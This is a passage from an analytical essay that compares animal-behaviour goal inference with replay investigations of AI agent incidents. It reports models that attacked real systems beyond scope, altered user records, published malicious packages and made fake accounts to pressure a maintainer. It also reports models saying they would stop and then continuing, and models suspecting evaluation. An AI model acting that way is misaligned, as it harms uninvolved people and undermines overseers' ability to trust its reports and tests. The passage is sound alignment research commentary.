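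Moving the coins in a test shows which goal the agent has already learned, but moving them during training changes which goal it learns. An ecologist who lengthens a bee's flights is usually trying only to find out which goal the bee already has.

In another game, the agent used keys to open chests and got a reward for each one it opened. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the limit, much as time is the limit for a bird on a short day. With 5 keys and 10 chests, an agent pursuing keys and one pursuing chests should both collect every key. When a maze held 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys were useless, but the trained agent still made detours to collect them all before opening the last chest.

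### Editing what a language model has seen

Language models, programs trained to produce text, now also work as agents that run commands on computers. Nobody can describe their training as a single reward for reaching a coin. Their behavior also depends on how they represent their situation, so an observer has to infer that representation as well as the goal.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to hack a practice target to find hidden information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it.

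One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had to attack a fictional company. It came across a real company with nearly the same name, wrote in its reasoning that the site was real, and then downloaded and altered user records. Anthropic's researchers replayed the episode from a point in the transcript, changing one detail at a time:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model used the real company's systems |
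|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

This environment is good for distinguishing between two accounts of what restrained the model, or failed to. Evidence that it had no permission mattered a great deal, and further evidence that the company was real did not. The second result is weaker than it seems, because the model already answered that the company was real 89% of the time, so the registration record added little. A fair comparison would be a replay with a plainly fictional company. The experiment also doesn't show why permission mattered. The model may give weight to the company's wishes, or it may simply follow whatever instruction it has read most recently.

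### Belief and indifference to harm

The case of another model, Claude Mythos 5, is harder to interpret. It published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed the package. The model wrote throughout that its surroundings were simulated. In July Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation. By September Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task, and that it should not have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

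Part of the evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident by itself. The copies judged 79% of the output to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan. When they added signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45%, much as before. Only a line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

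A small model shows what these replays can and cannot separate. Suppose that finishing the task is worth *V* to the agent, that harming a real system costs it *H*, and that it gives a probability *p* to the system being real. It goes ahead when

*V* > *pH*

An agent that cares a lot about harm (*H* = 10*V*) goes ahead if it is nearly sure the system is simulated (*p* = 0.05). A callous agent (*H* = 0.5*V*) also goes ahead, even if it is nearly sure the system is real (*p* = 0.95). The ordinary replays fit either description. The unambiguous line sets *p* to about 1, where the careful agent would stop and the callous one would continue, so the result with that line counts against the callous description.

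This still leaves a wide range for *H*. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. If it would proceed at 5% but stop if it were certain, *H* lies between *V* and 20*V*. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2%, and at 1% the upper limit rises to 100*V*. The honeybees' load cost posed a similar problem, since a suitable value could make either currency fit the data, but here nobody has measured *p* independently. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses the general problem, where behavior only partly determines an agent's reward and its beliefs about the world, and examines which actions an observer can still predict in a changed environment.

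### A weight that did not carry over

We can use a second investigation to check whether this rough account of Mythos 5 holds in another setting. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the model's hacking skills when the model attacked people uninvolved in the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

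Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack with simulated responses. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model reads when it resumes a long task, inserting up to 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. When asked, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope once about four edits had been made. When left to continue, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

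If we take those answers as a measure of *p*, the model attacked when *p* was close to 1, so *H* had to be smaller than *V*. Anthropic's unambiguous line had implied that *H* was larger, so no fixed weight on harm fits both.

The description of the task may omit something, most likely timing. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns passed before the model's next harmful step. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before that step, 55% after one turn, 45% after two and 40% after three. The unambiguous line was also very recent, while AISI's edits were in a summary from which the model could continue for up to 50 turns. But the incidents differed in other ways, including the kind of attack and how explicit the added text was. Placing the same line at different distances from the harmful step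 in both transcripts would show how much of the conflict is due to recency.

The model's answers also may not measure the *p* that governs its actions. Six of the seven models in AISI's comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

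Anthropic also let newer models take over at the point where an older one was about to do harm. The figures below are the shares of replays in which the new model did not take the harmful step on its next turn:

| Model taking over | Mythos 5's transcript | Internal research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | Just under 50% |
| Opus 4.8 | About 80% | About 25% | Just under 50% |
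| Mythos 5.1 | About 85% | About 75% | About 82% |

The first transcript alone suggests that Opus 5 is the most cautious of the three models, but the second suggests the opposite. In the second transcript, an unreleased research model had lost its assigned target and decided that neighboring computers belonged to other competitors in the exercise. Opus 5 may have accepted that conclusion because it was already in the transcript. Mythos 5.1's caution carried over much better, although there were only three decision points, and each replay began with another model's reasoning and lasted a single turn.

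These investigations were meant to explain particular incidents, so it would be unfair to fault them for not fitting a goal and using it to predict new cases. But without that step, they are closer to Eisenreich's comparison of macaques in a chair and a cage than to the studies that fitted a utility function and tested it on new gambles.

### Subjects that suspect a test

The laboratory itself can affect how an animal behaves. A starling may stay wary of hawks in a cage where there are none, and the pigeons that wouldn't leave a patch may have been avoiding a light. The wording of a task can also give a language model a good idea of what the experimenter hopes to learn, and the model may behave accordingly, which no starling is known to have done.

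The UK institute returned to the subject in December 2026 with *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the institute's tests of new models before release. In one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it, and the figure doesn't show whether the model acted differently as a result. But it does show how little such a test can reveal about a model that suspects nothing. Imagine two models that each do something harmful in 1% of runs when they suspect a test. When they don't, the first still does so in 1% of runs and the second in 50%. If 96% of test runs arouse suspicion, the expected results are:

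| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs per 100 in the test | 1 | 3 |
| Harmful runs per 100 if only 10% arouse suspicion | 1 | 45 |

A hundred test runs could easily fail to tell these models apart. More runs would help, but only 4 in every 100 would be informative, and those might be unusual in other ways, such as being shorter or simpler.

A blogger writing as cheema (2026) makes a related complaint about Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. Cheema objects that neither figure measures the direction or size of the effect on those choices. That seems right. The direction matters because a model that behaves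 better when it suspects a test and one that behaves more recklessly because it thinks nothing is real would both add to the 43%.

Researchers have sometimes dropped a comparison for this reason. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the results. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, expected to learn little about the alignment of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 without substantial further experiments, because it found them so aware of being tested.

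Models' suspicion that they are being tested also makes the improvement in newer models harder to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training are responsible, and it found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues thought that part of the improvement they saw in a still newer model, Opus 5.5, might come from the model noticing that it might be in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents these explanations as a disagreement between the two organizations, but both could be partly true.

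Making a test more realistic changes two of a model's beliefs at once, whether anyone can get hurt and whether someone is grading it, so realism alone won't fully separate their effects. A model that concludes its target is simulated may attack because nobody can get hurt, or behave well because it expects to be graded. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which in that experiment was true. An experimenter could vary the two beliefs separately by testing a model on a real system or by giving it a harmless simulated practice run that nobody scores. What a model admits may also depend on its audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question came as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise.

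### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Trained AI systems are in some respects easier to test than animals. Researchers can more or less return a language model to the moment before a choice, change one fact and watch it choose again 25 times. Ecologists can't do this with a starling, so they have to worry that it has become hungrier or more practiced between trials. But a replay keeps everything already in the transcript, including earlier harmful steps, and Anthropic warns that some of the misbehavior in its replays may just continue what came before.

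Researchers can also question the model. Its answers are informative when treated as one more kind of behavior, but they are a poor substitute for watching what it does. Anthropic asked its internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 responses, the model said it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it continued the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated.

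Knowing the training objective is of limited help in predicting what an agent will pursue. In CoinRun, the researchers wrote the reward themselves, but it only narrowed the candidates to goals that would have scored well in training, including moving right. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love than about having descendants.

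Ecologists can use fitness arguments to narrow the candidates further. Researchers have no comparable argument for narrowing the possible goals of a model trained on an enormous range of text and tasks to one or two. Anthropic searched its models' training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no definite root cause. Someone reading the same transcripts could propose that the model's goal is to finish the task, satisfy the operator or stay consistent with what it has already written, but would have little reason beyond the behavior itself to prefer one of these.

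A trained system may not have a stable goal to find. Langosco and colleagues tried to make this possibility precise by comparing how probable an agent's path through a grid would be if it were seeking some square with how probable the path would be if it were following a fixed policy with no goal. They calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and about a 7% probability for one that had only memorized a route and got lost when its starting point moved. The method worked because the grid had few squares and each candidate goal was a single square. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments, and that it is hard to say in advance which goals to consider.

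Mythos 5's response to reminders is an unclear case. An agent with a fixed weight on staying in scope should not need the rule repeated three turns later. A tendency to continue what it has been doing explains the decline at least as well, and would be closer to the pigeons' habit of staying where they last found food than to a currency in the ecological sense.
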